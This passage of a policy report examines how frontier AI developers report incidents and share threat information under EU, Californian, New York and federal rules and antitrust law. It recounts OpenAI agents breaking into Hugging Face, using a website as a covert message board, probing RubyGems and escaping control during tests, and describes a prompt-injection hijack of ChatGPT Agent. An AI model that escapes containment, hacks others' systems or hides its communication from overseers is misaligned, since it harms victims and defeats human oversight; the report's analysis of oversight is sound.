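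Developers can also learn about jailbreaks of each other's models from outside evaluators. Under Measure 3.5, signatories commit to giving an adequate number of evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. A signatory may not take legal action against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Other developers can therefore read about a jailbreak roughly six weeks after the first company hears of it. The company may delay publication for longer if it would materially increase a systemic risk. This is likely to be true of the jailbreaks that other developers most need to know about, so private sharing remains the faster option for those.

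### Whether signatories must share with one another

The final Code doesn't oblige developers to share threat information with one another. It addresses the subject only in a recital, one of the introductory statements that explain the commitments. In this recital, the signatories recognise the advantages of working together, for example by sharing methods and infrastructure for testing models. They also recognise that cooperation "may involve entering into agreements to share information" about systemic risks, as long as they protect sensitive information and comply with EU law, including competition law.

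Even this sentence may not be about competitors. The sentence before it is about companies that license, modify or build on a model, and about researchers and civil society, so "such cooperation" most naturally refers to them. The recital only later mentions relations between developers, where it refers to working with the AI Office to foster collaboration among them. On a generous reading, the Code encourages developers to share information and clearly allows agreements like the Forum's, but on a strict reading it encourages them to share only ways of testing models and permits other sharing.

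The commitments include little about sharing threat information among developers. Developers may use forecasts made jointly with other providers when they estimate how soon their models will reach a new level of risk. One example of a safety measure is giving others tools to reduce risks from the model. A developer would not learn through either provision about an attacker that another developer has just banned.

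The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) put slightly more emphasis on cooperation than the final code. Its drafting principles say that many commitments should support cooperation, for example by getting developers to share safety infrastructure and best practices. But none of its 16 commitments for models with systemic risk was about developers exchanging threat information, and its commitment on incidents was almost the same as the final one.

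The draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. In the final text, non-retaliation is one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture". The change may matter for incident reporting, because an employee who disagrees with a decision not to report is one of the few people who could tell the AI Office about the incident.

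### What the AI Office passes back

Reporting would help other developers more directly if the AI Office used what it learned to warn them. The Code allows for this by requiring signatories to consider relevant information from the AI Office when they identify risks, whether the Office contacts them directly or publishes a warning. But the Code doesn't require the Office to send anything, and it sets no deadline for warnings. Secrecy rules in the Act also limit what the Office may reveal about a company's report.

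In the theft example, the AI Office could probably warn others about the storage software without naming the victim. Such a general warning would reveal few secrets, but it would have to be specific enough to act on, and other developers might guess whose weights were stolen. The AI Office is not publicly known to have passed on a warning from an incident report. It may have done so privately, but for now developers have no good reason to count on it.

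The AI Office also chairs the Signatory Taskforce, a group of companies that have signed the Code, set up to help them apply it consistently. At its fourth meeting, on July 17, 2026, the AI Office presented ways to support monitoring and risk assessment with data on how people use a model, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The participants also discussed copyright and what companies must disclose about the programs that collect their training data.

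Another topic was marginal-risk clauses, which CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes as provisions that let a company change its approach to safety when competitors release capable but possibly unsafe models. The AI Office insisted that companies use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Better information sharing would help, because a company that knows little about a rival's safeguards can easily persuade itself that they are poor.

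Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in the day before the meeting, but neither of CADE's accounts mentions it. The Taskforce seems to be a place to discuss methods. It had met four times by the first summer of enforcement, so it would be too slow for sharing fresh threat indicators.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to report has applied since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for the first year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the delay was meant to give companies time to work with the AI Office. Developers have until August 2, 2027, to comply for models released before August 2, 2025.

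The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build on others' models, so it can now learn of an incident even if the developer doesn't report it.

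OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. OpenAI learned of its agents' role on July 20, so the Code's deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have been July 25. The report isn't public, so outsiders can't compare it with what OpenAI announced. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to file it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a consultancy's commentary, doubts that even this incident was reportable.

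OpenAI did not report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, according to independent researchers, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

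Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That inference is reasonable, but a narrow reading isn't necessarily wrong. Using someone's website as a message board is a nuisance to the owner and a worrying sign about the agents, but it doesn't clearly cause any of the Act's four harms. If the researchers are right about RubyGems, whether OpenAI had to report depends on what the agents achieved, since a failed attempt would be a near miss. Earlier in September the Commission urged developers to take incident reporting seriously, but the threshold for reporting is still unclear.

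In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their summer incidents. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and how companies monitor their models' use. These topics overlap with the duties in the August requests, so she may have meant those or a later set.

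Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, calls this an investigation and adds that lawyers contest how far the Act reaches. One difficulty is that the agents were taking part in internal tests, while the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market. The Code is broader, because its signatories promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, so they would find it awkward to argue that an incident doesn't count because it happened during a test. However, the Code is voluntary, so it can't extend the AI Office's legal powers.

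A newer EU law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, does not appear to have changed the reporting duty. In September Euractiv still described the duty in the Act's original terms, and in December Mätzler treated the Article 55 obligations as fully in force. This evidence is indirect, so a company deciding whether to report should check the current wording of Article 55.

### Near misses and jailbreaks without harm

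The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers don't have to report one when it occurs. The same goes for a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause serious harm, however well it works. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) places an OpenAI incident involving a wiki below the serious-incident threshold.

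Some of this information reaches the AI Office later. A near miss connected with a serious incident should be included in the report on that incident. A near miss that seriously undermines the case for a model's safety should lead to an updated Model Report. The company has a "reasonable amount of time" to prepare the update, then five business days to submit it. For its most capable models, it must usually provide an update every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a better one is about to replace it. By the time the AI Office receives an update, another developer's agents may have done the same thing with worse results.

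OpenAI's agents showed early signs of trouble in May, June and early July 2026. Unless one of those events caused serious harm, the Code required no incident report before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The Forum would keep the sharing of near misses voluntary, so that telling a competitor about one never creates a duty to report it. Companies can choose what to share, and a frank account of a mistake is more useful than a form from which a lawyer has removed the detail.

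One reason to require developers to report near misses is that serious incidents are rare. Suppose that six developers each have 20 near misses a year in which agents escape a test environment, and that one serious incident occurs for every 60 near misses. If developers reported only serious incidents, the AI Office would receive about two reports a year, too few to show a pattern. Each developer would know about its own 20 near misses, but only someone who saw all 120 could tell, for example, that half of them involved the same kind of software. Voluntary sharing could achieve this if every company took part, but the free-rider problem makes that less likely.

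But a duty to report every near miss would go too far. Almost any successful jailbreak could have led to a serious incident, so the Code's definition might cover thousands of events a month. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Even 100 people couldn't do much with so many reports, and the important ones would be hard to find.

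A narrower duty would make more sense. It could cover cases in which a model gains access to outside systems without permission, or disables the controls meant to contain it, even if nobody is harmed. These events are much rarer than jailbreaks, and a developer can recognise them without first deciding what counts as serious harm. The Forum's objection would also be much weaker, because a company would have to report the event whether or not it had told its competitors. Staying silent in the Forum would then gain it nothing unless it also planned to hide the event from the AI Office. Jailbreaks that have caused no harm could stay in the voluntary channels, where the engineers who receive them can test them the same day.

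## Reporting and sharing with the United States and other governments

The United States has no federal law that requires AI developers to report serious incidents of the kind the EU's AI Act covers, but two states have passed their own reporting laws. California's has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Most other threat reporting by developers to the American and British governments is voluntary.

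### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), SB 53 for short, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, or have started to. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text that the governor signed in September 2025 recognises four kinds:

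- someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control. The deception trigger is the only one that doesn't require harm to people or property, and it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it.

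New York's RAISE Act uses the same four triggers and the same computing threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which would include any widely used chatbot.

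| Law | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |
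| EU, AI Act and Code | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | August 2, 2025 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law firm Wiley points out that in New York this doesn't replace the 72-hour report.

A report to either state can be short. It needs the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file one, so a victim that finds an intruder in its systems doesn't have to wait for the developer to report it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to California's portal.

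Both laws require any company that has trained a large enough model to report, but only companies with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to do so. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even $3 million is trivial for the largest developers, who probably worry more about the publicity of being sued by an attorney general.

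Large developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months. A state could learn from these summaries about problems long before anyone is hurt, such as the warning signs in OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face break-in. But the developer writes the summary and can describe such problems in general terms, or omit them if it doesn't think they bear on catastrophic risk.

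Neither law requires the state to warn other developers. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, the governor, the legislature and appropriate state agencies. New York may pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". For the most part, other developers will see only annual reports of anonymised totals, which California must produce from January 2027 and New York from January 2028.

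New York's new office could change this, because it may consider further requirements on "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". Without the comma after "information", the phrase would clearly mean plans for sharing information after an incident. Even with the comma, the office could plausibly require developers to have such plans, and perhaps to say whom they would warn.

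SB 53 also protects safety staff who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or responsible people inside the company about a serious danger. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among those recipients, so it may offer little help to an employee in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissed researchers.

### One theft under three laws

In the EU example, the company whose model weights were stolen must report the theft to the AI Office by February 6, 2027, five days after discovering it. The company doesn't have to report the theft to California or New York, because it hasn't hurt anyone.

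At 9 a.m. on Friday, February 12, the company learns that the thieves have used the model to irreversibly damage a power grid in Spain, and that a hospital patient died in the blackout. Several reporting deadlines start running at that point.

| Due | Recipient | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, February 13, 9 a.m. | Police or another appropriate authority | Both state laws, if more people are in imminent danger |
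| Sunday, February 14 | AI Office | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Monday, February 15, 9 a.m. | New York's office | Stolen weights resulted in a death |
| Monday, February 22 | AI Office | A person's death |
| Saturday, February 27 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Stolen weights resulted in a death |

The company would be sensible to mention the death in its Sunday report to the AI Office and to send much the same facts to New York the next morning. To meet the deadlines, it mostly needs to have the facts in one place and a lawyer on call at the weekend. The larger problem is the eleven days before February 12, when other developers could still have checked whether the same thief had got into their systems. During those days, the AI Office would have known about the theft for roughly half the time, and the two states would not have known at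 all.

The break-in at Hugging Face was a real test of these laws. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office. New York's law had not yet taken effect, and SB 53 didn't apply, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The reason is clear from the law's text. The agents injured nobody and, as far as anyone knows, did far less than $1 billion of damage. The deception trigger comes closest, since the agents communicated without OpenAI's knowledge, but someone would still have to show that they deceived the company and that this materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the law's author, called the gap a mistake. In August, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself had asked California to strengthen the law.

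California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sought the information by other means. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October. In November the state sued under its law against unfair business practices. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

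These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. The figure of 80 is also hard to compare with the 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October, because the two counts may use different definitions. Still, four months after the break-in, the state was in court over information that a reporting duty might have given it within days. A duty would have made much less difference to the first news of the break-in, because OpenAI announced it sooner than any of the three laws would have required, but it matters more for incidents that a company doesn't announce.

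### Federal proposals

As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models, so developers would have to show the federal government more than they do now. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could learn of near misses as they happened.

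A regulator that evaluated a model in March may not know what the model's agents did in June unless the developer is also required to report incidents. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start.

Congress may not need to replace the state reporting rules. All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. California and New York may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least about as strict as the state's own, and a developer can then choose to follow that instead. A developer that does so might no longer have to send California anything, but it would have to send New York a copy of each federal report at the same time as it reports to the federal government.

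Because guidance documents count, a state could give legal force to a federal standard that is otherwise optional. A developer that chose to follow the standard and then failed to would break state law. Duball reported in October that companies were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump laid out. If the framework takes the form of federal guidance and its incident reporting is strict enough, the states could consider it.

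CISA has also been working on a general rule for reporting cyber incidents, under a 2022 law about critical infrastructure. In February 2026, it hoped to make an announcement about the rule within weeks, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The rule could matter to a large AI developer that suffers a break-in. It would be less suited to cases where the developer's own agents break into another organization's systems, because the duty to report falls on the victim.

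### What government testers and developers tell each other

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI (now SpaceXSI) joined in May 2026. xAI is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, so its agreement lets CAISI learn about a major developer outside that group. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcements name Amazon or Meta.

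Developers give CAISI access to models before release, often including versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions because they can't measure how much information a model can provide about nerve agents if it refuses to answer. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that specialists from across the government may take part, that some tests can happen in classified settings, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. In return, the developer gets findings it can use to improve its product. A classified test might draw on intelligence about real attackers that the company could never collect itself, but its engineers may not be allowed to see all the results.

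OpenAI described one such exchange in September 2025. CAISI's staff had found two new security flaws while testing ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use websites on a person's behalf. They combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which plants instructions in material the agent reads. An attacker could then control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. The attack worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day.

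The UK's AI Security Institute has similar voluntary arrangements. In the same account, OpenAI said it had given the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, model versions without the usual refusals, and internal policy guidance. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some by changing its software and others by retraining the filters that screen requests.

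These cases are good evidence that government testers find problems a well-funded developer has missed, and that the developer acts on them. But they come from a company's blog post about its own successes, and the company would be less likely to include findings it disputed or ignored.

CAISI could help other developers by testing their models for flaws that the first company has already fixed. Hijacking attacks can affect any agent that reads web pages, and CAISI tests several companies' models, so it could try the same attack on the next agent it receives without revealing where the idea came from. Rivals would then benefit from one company's openness, and most of the antitrust problem would be avoided because the competitors wouldn't be talking to one another. NIST says the agreements support information sharing, but doesn't explain whether CAISI may use one developer's weaknesses to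 test another's models. Its announcement also doesn't mention any duty to notify CAISI of incidents.

### The AI-ISAC

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Existing ISACs serve single sectors such as water, finance or healthcare. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first to cover a technology, and would aim to share information about AI security threats across all critical infrastructure.

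That purpose sets it apart from the Forum. Suppose a developer catches a group using its model to write malware for a particular water company's pumps. Other AI developers can look for the group among their customers, but the waterworks operators who most need the warning aren't in the Forum, and the developer may not know whom to call. An AI-ISAC could pass the warning to the water sector's own centre within hours, and could relay a utility's findings to the developers whose models the attackers had used.

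On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, gave an update on the planned AI information-sharing center. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), Andersen knew of no timeline for the launch and described the plan as "a pre-decisional memo right now that's working its way through". Officials were still weighing several options, including how to divide leadership between government and industry. They wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they also wanted to design the center so that industry wouldn't feel the need to build a parallel group later.

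In March, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, still described the official centre as something the Action Plan called for, and it does not appear to have opened since. Industry doesn't seem to have waited for it, and by August the Open Secure AI Alliance was planning its own exchange for threats involving AI agents. CNAS also says the administration's approach relies heavily on voluntary cooperation under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which gives companies legal protection when they share cyber threat information.

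Until the centre exists, a developer that wants to warn the government can use CISA's ordinary channels. In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a playbook for sharing AI security information through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership of agencies and companies. Its processes are voluntary and predate the agent incidents of 2026 by more than a year.

### Exchange between governments

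A company that reports an incident to the AI Office can't assume that California or US federal authorities will learn of it, or vice versa. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if they have a confidentiality arrangement that gives adequate protection. The Commission is not publicly known to have one with CAISI, California or New York for AI incident reports. California's SB 53 lists no foreign authorities among its permitted recipients. New York's phrase "other governmental entities" might include the AI Office, though legislators may have meant only American bodies. For now, the company's legal department sends each authority a separate report.

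The United States and China have gone further on paper. On September 25, 2026, after a state visit by President Xi, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day but wrote "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report.

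In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would promptly alert each other to serious incidents involving their models and exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. He gave no start date. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that month, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

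The channel would mainly serve to prevent misunderstandings between governments. If the health portal that an OpenAI agent breached in June had been Chinese rather than Australian, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to American servers and concluded that an American intelligence agency was responsible. A call within a day, explaining that a company's agent had gone astray and that the company had stopped it, could prevent a dangerous response. China might doubt the call, since a government that had carried out the attack could say the same thing. The alert would be more convincing if it came before China noticed the intrusion and included indicators that Chinese investigators could check.

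But the US government can give such a warning only if it knows about the incident, and no federal AI law requires the developer to report it. A breach that hurts nobody would probably fall outside both state laws. Even if the breach were reportable, the report could take 15 days to reach California, which may then decide whether to inform the federal government. A prompt alert to the Chinese government would therefore depend on the developer choosing to tell the federal government itself.

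## What competition law allows competitors to exchange

A developer can report an incident to a government without worrying much about competition law. Sending the same facts to a rival is riskier, because the law restricts what competitors may tell each other and what they may decide together. American and European law probably allow developers to exchange most information about attackers, jailbreaks and incidents. The risk becomes serious when they exchange commercial plans or agree on how to treat a customer. No court appears to have ruled on an exchange of AI threat information, so these conclusions rest on cases from other industries.

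### How American courts judge an exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost every business contract restrains someone, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. As Felstead explains, courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, so the companies can't defend them by showing that they did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

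Both tests require an agreement. If developer A delays a model because its own evaluations produced alarming results, A hasn't broken section 1, even if developer B then independently does the same. If A and B promise each other to delay, their arrangement resembles an agreement to restrict output, and a court might condemn it without considering the evaluation results.

Exchanging information is not illegal per se. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that even an exchange of prices can sometimes make a market more competitive. But an exchange can break the law without any price fixing, as Singh points out in an article on the antitrust risks of AI security alliances. Courts consider how few competitors there are, and whether the information is recent, detailed, secret and about the future. If six AI developers told one another their unpublished prices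 for next quarter, every one of these factors would count against them. But a developer that receives an attacker's network address from a competitor learns nothing about what that competitor will charge or sell.

The closest precedent for sharing indicators may be a 1925 Supreme Court case about cement. In the early 1920s, American manufacturers sold cement for specific building jobs at a price agreed in advance. When the market price rose, some contractors overstated how much cement a job needed and used the surplus elsewhere. The manufacturers shared details of these contracts to catch them, and the Court held that this was lawful. In 1969 the Court ruled against an exchange of prices among makers of cardboard boxes, but it distinguished the cement case because those manufacturers had been protecting themselves against fraud. AI developers that share information about fraudulent accounts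 are doing something similar.

A good cause doesn't justify an agreement that harms competition, though. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of antitrust experts' views, cites the case as a reason safety benefits may not be allowed to offset competitive harm. Companies that share threat information have less need of a safety defence, because they can defend the sharing by its effect on competition. A model that fewer people can jailbreak is a better product, and its developer still competes on price, quality and everything else.

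### Official guidance since 2014

Some companies were reluctant to share information on cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. In April 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, responded to this concern. In a joint statement quoted by Just Security, they said that antitrust was not and should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that threat information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The Justice Department had already taken this position in 2000, when it told the Electric Power Research Institute that it didn't intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange such information.

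The same reasoning applies well to a proxy address or a jailbreak. But the statement is about cybersecurity, and it describes only how two agencies intend to use their powers. It doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can also bring antitrust cases.

In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their more general guidance, the 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors. The guidelines had explained how the agencies would analyse joint projects, and set out "safety zones" for projects they would normally leave alone. According to Winston & Strawn's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*, the agencies withdrew them because such documents no longer reflected modern business and recent case law. They issued no replacement and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal as an FTC commissioner and now chairs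 the agency, has said that it left millions of businesses "in the dark".

AI developers lost less than this suggests. One safety zone, as Felstead describes it, covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could take its place. An arrangement among six of the largest AI developers would have struggled to meet either condition. The explanation of how the agencies would analyse a project outside the zones was more useful to them.

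In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines. In its announcement, the FTC asked which topics and technologies needed guidance, and gave information and data sharing as one example. Comments closed on April 24, and several organisations, including the research institute RAND, asked for guidance on AI security. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update as still in progress. Some of the experts consulted for it wanted safe harbours back, and one complained that the case law on information sharing had become less clear since the agencies withdrew their older guidance. The agencies do not appear to have published new guidelines since.

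### What the 2015 Act covers

Congress gave companies firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act). Under its antitrust exemption, private entities don't violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure", or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. The exemption changes what counts as a violation, so it also protects companies against private lawsuits, which a policy statement can't do.

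The Act defines a cyber threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify one or more of the following:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as unusual traffic that seems to be probing a system for weaknesses
- a security vulnerability, or a method of exploiting one or defeating a security control
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into enabling such an attack
- malicious remote control of a system
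- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including what information the attacker took
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law prohibits disclosing it

The definition covers whole methods of attack as well as single signs such as a network address. But a cybersecurity threat must involve an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the data in it. The Act also excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. The table applies these definitions to AI threat information, though no court has confirmed the answers.

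| Threat information | Does it fit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords or API keys | Yes | They give an intruder access to a system |
| Logs of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face | Yes | They describe the intrusion and the harm it did |
| Hidden instructions that make an AI agent hand over a user's files | Yes | They defeat a control that protects data |
| A jailbreak that gets a model to write malware | Arguably | The malware threatens computers, but the safeguard may not count as a security control |
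| Accounts used for adversarial distillation | Arguably | The access is fraudulent, but the main complaint may be a breach of terms |
| Accounts that ran fake dating profiles | Probably not | The operators deceived people and did not attack computers |
| A jailbreak that gets instructions for a biological weapon | Probably not | The threat is to people's health |
| A finding that an unreleased model could help make such a weapon | Probably not | Nobody has attacked a system |

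A single discovery can produce some information that the exemption covers and some that it may not. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of flaws in widely used software. Each flaw is a security vulnerability, so Anthropic could describe it to a competitor under the exemption. But the speed at which an unreleased model can find flaws is information about the model's ability, which fits the definition poorly, although the competitor may need it just as urgently.

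Just Security concludes that the 2015 Act doesn't cover the current risks from AI models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that exchanges of relevant research between developers could fall within the Act's existing wording. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the Act covers much of what developers know about attacks on computers, including their own, but little of what they know about biological misuse or loss of control. Section 1 applies as usual to information outside the exemption, so sharing it isn't automatically illegal.

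Under another provision, the Act doesn't permit price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanging prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning", even as part of an exchange about a real cyber threat. If a developer adds its launch schedule to a report on a break-in, the exemption doesn't cover the schedule.

### Expiry and renewal since 2025

The 2015 Act lapsed on September 30, 2025, at the end of its original ten-year term. On November 12, Congress revived it until January 30, 2026, in the law that reopened the federal government, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. After a second lapse of four days, a spending law signed on February 3 extended the Act to September 30, 2026, with retroactive effect from the first expiry (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*,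 2026). Companies that kept sharing during the gaps were therefore protected in the end, but they couldn't have known that at the time.

The February renewal changed only the expiry date (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*), so it did not settle how the definitions apply to AI. In September, a stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

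A longer renewal depends on the annual defence bill. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported in November that the House version contains a ten-year extension and the Senate version doesn't. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will support a long extension only if Congress also restricts past practices at the cybersecurity agency CISA that he regards as a threat to free speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) had described the same deadlock a month earlier. The deadlock has little to do with whether companies should exchange threat information, which the Trump administration's senior cyber officials and 35 business groups all want the law to keep protecting.

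If the Act lapses on December 11, exchanges made before then stay protected. Later exchanges would not be exempt until Congress restored the exemption, and companies would again rely on section 1 and the 2014 statement. Most exchanges of technical indicators would probably still be lawful, but a company might have to prove it in court.

### The European Union's rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It applies to American companies when their conduct affects competition in the EU, and the 2015 Act gives them no protection there. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

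A concerted practice is a looser form of cooperation than an agreement. Companies engage in one when they knowingly reduce the uncertainty about how each will behave in the market, even if they promise each other nothing. In a 2009 case about five Dutch mobile phone operators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough. It also confirmed that courts may presume that a company which stays in the market uses what it hears from competitors. So if company A tells its competitor B what it plans to charge, B can be held liable even if it only listens. B should object at once and make clear that it won't use the information, or report the exchange to the authorities.

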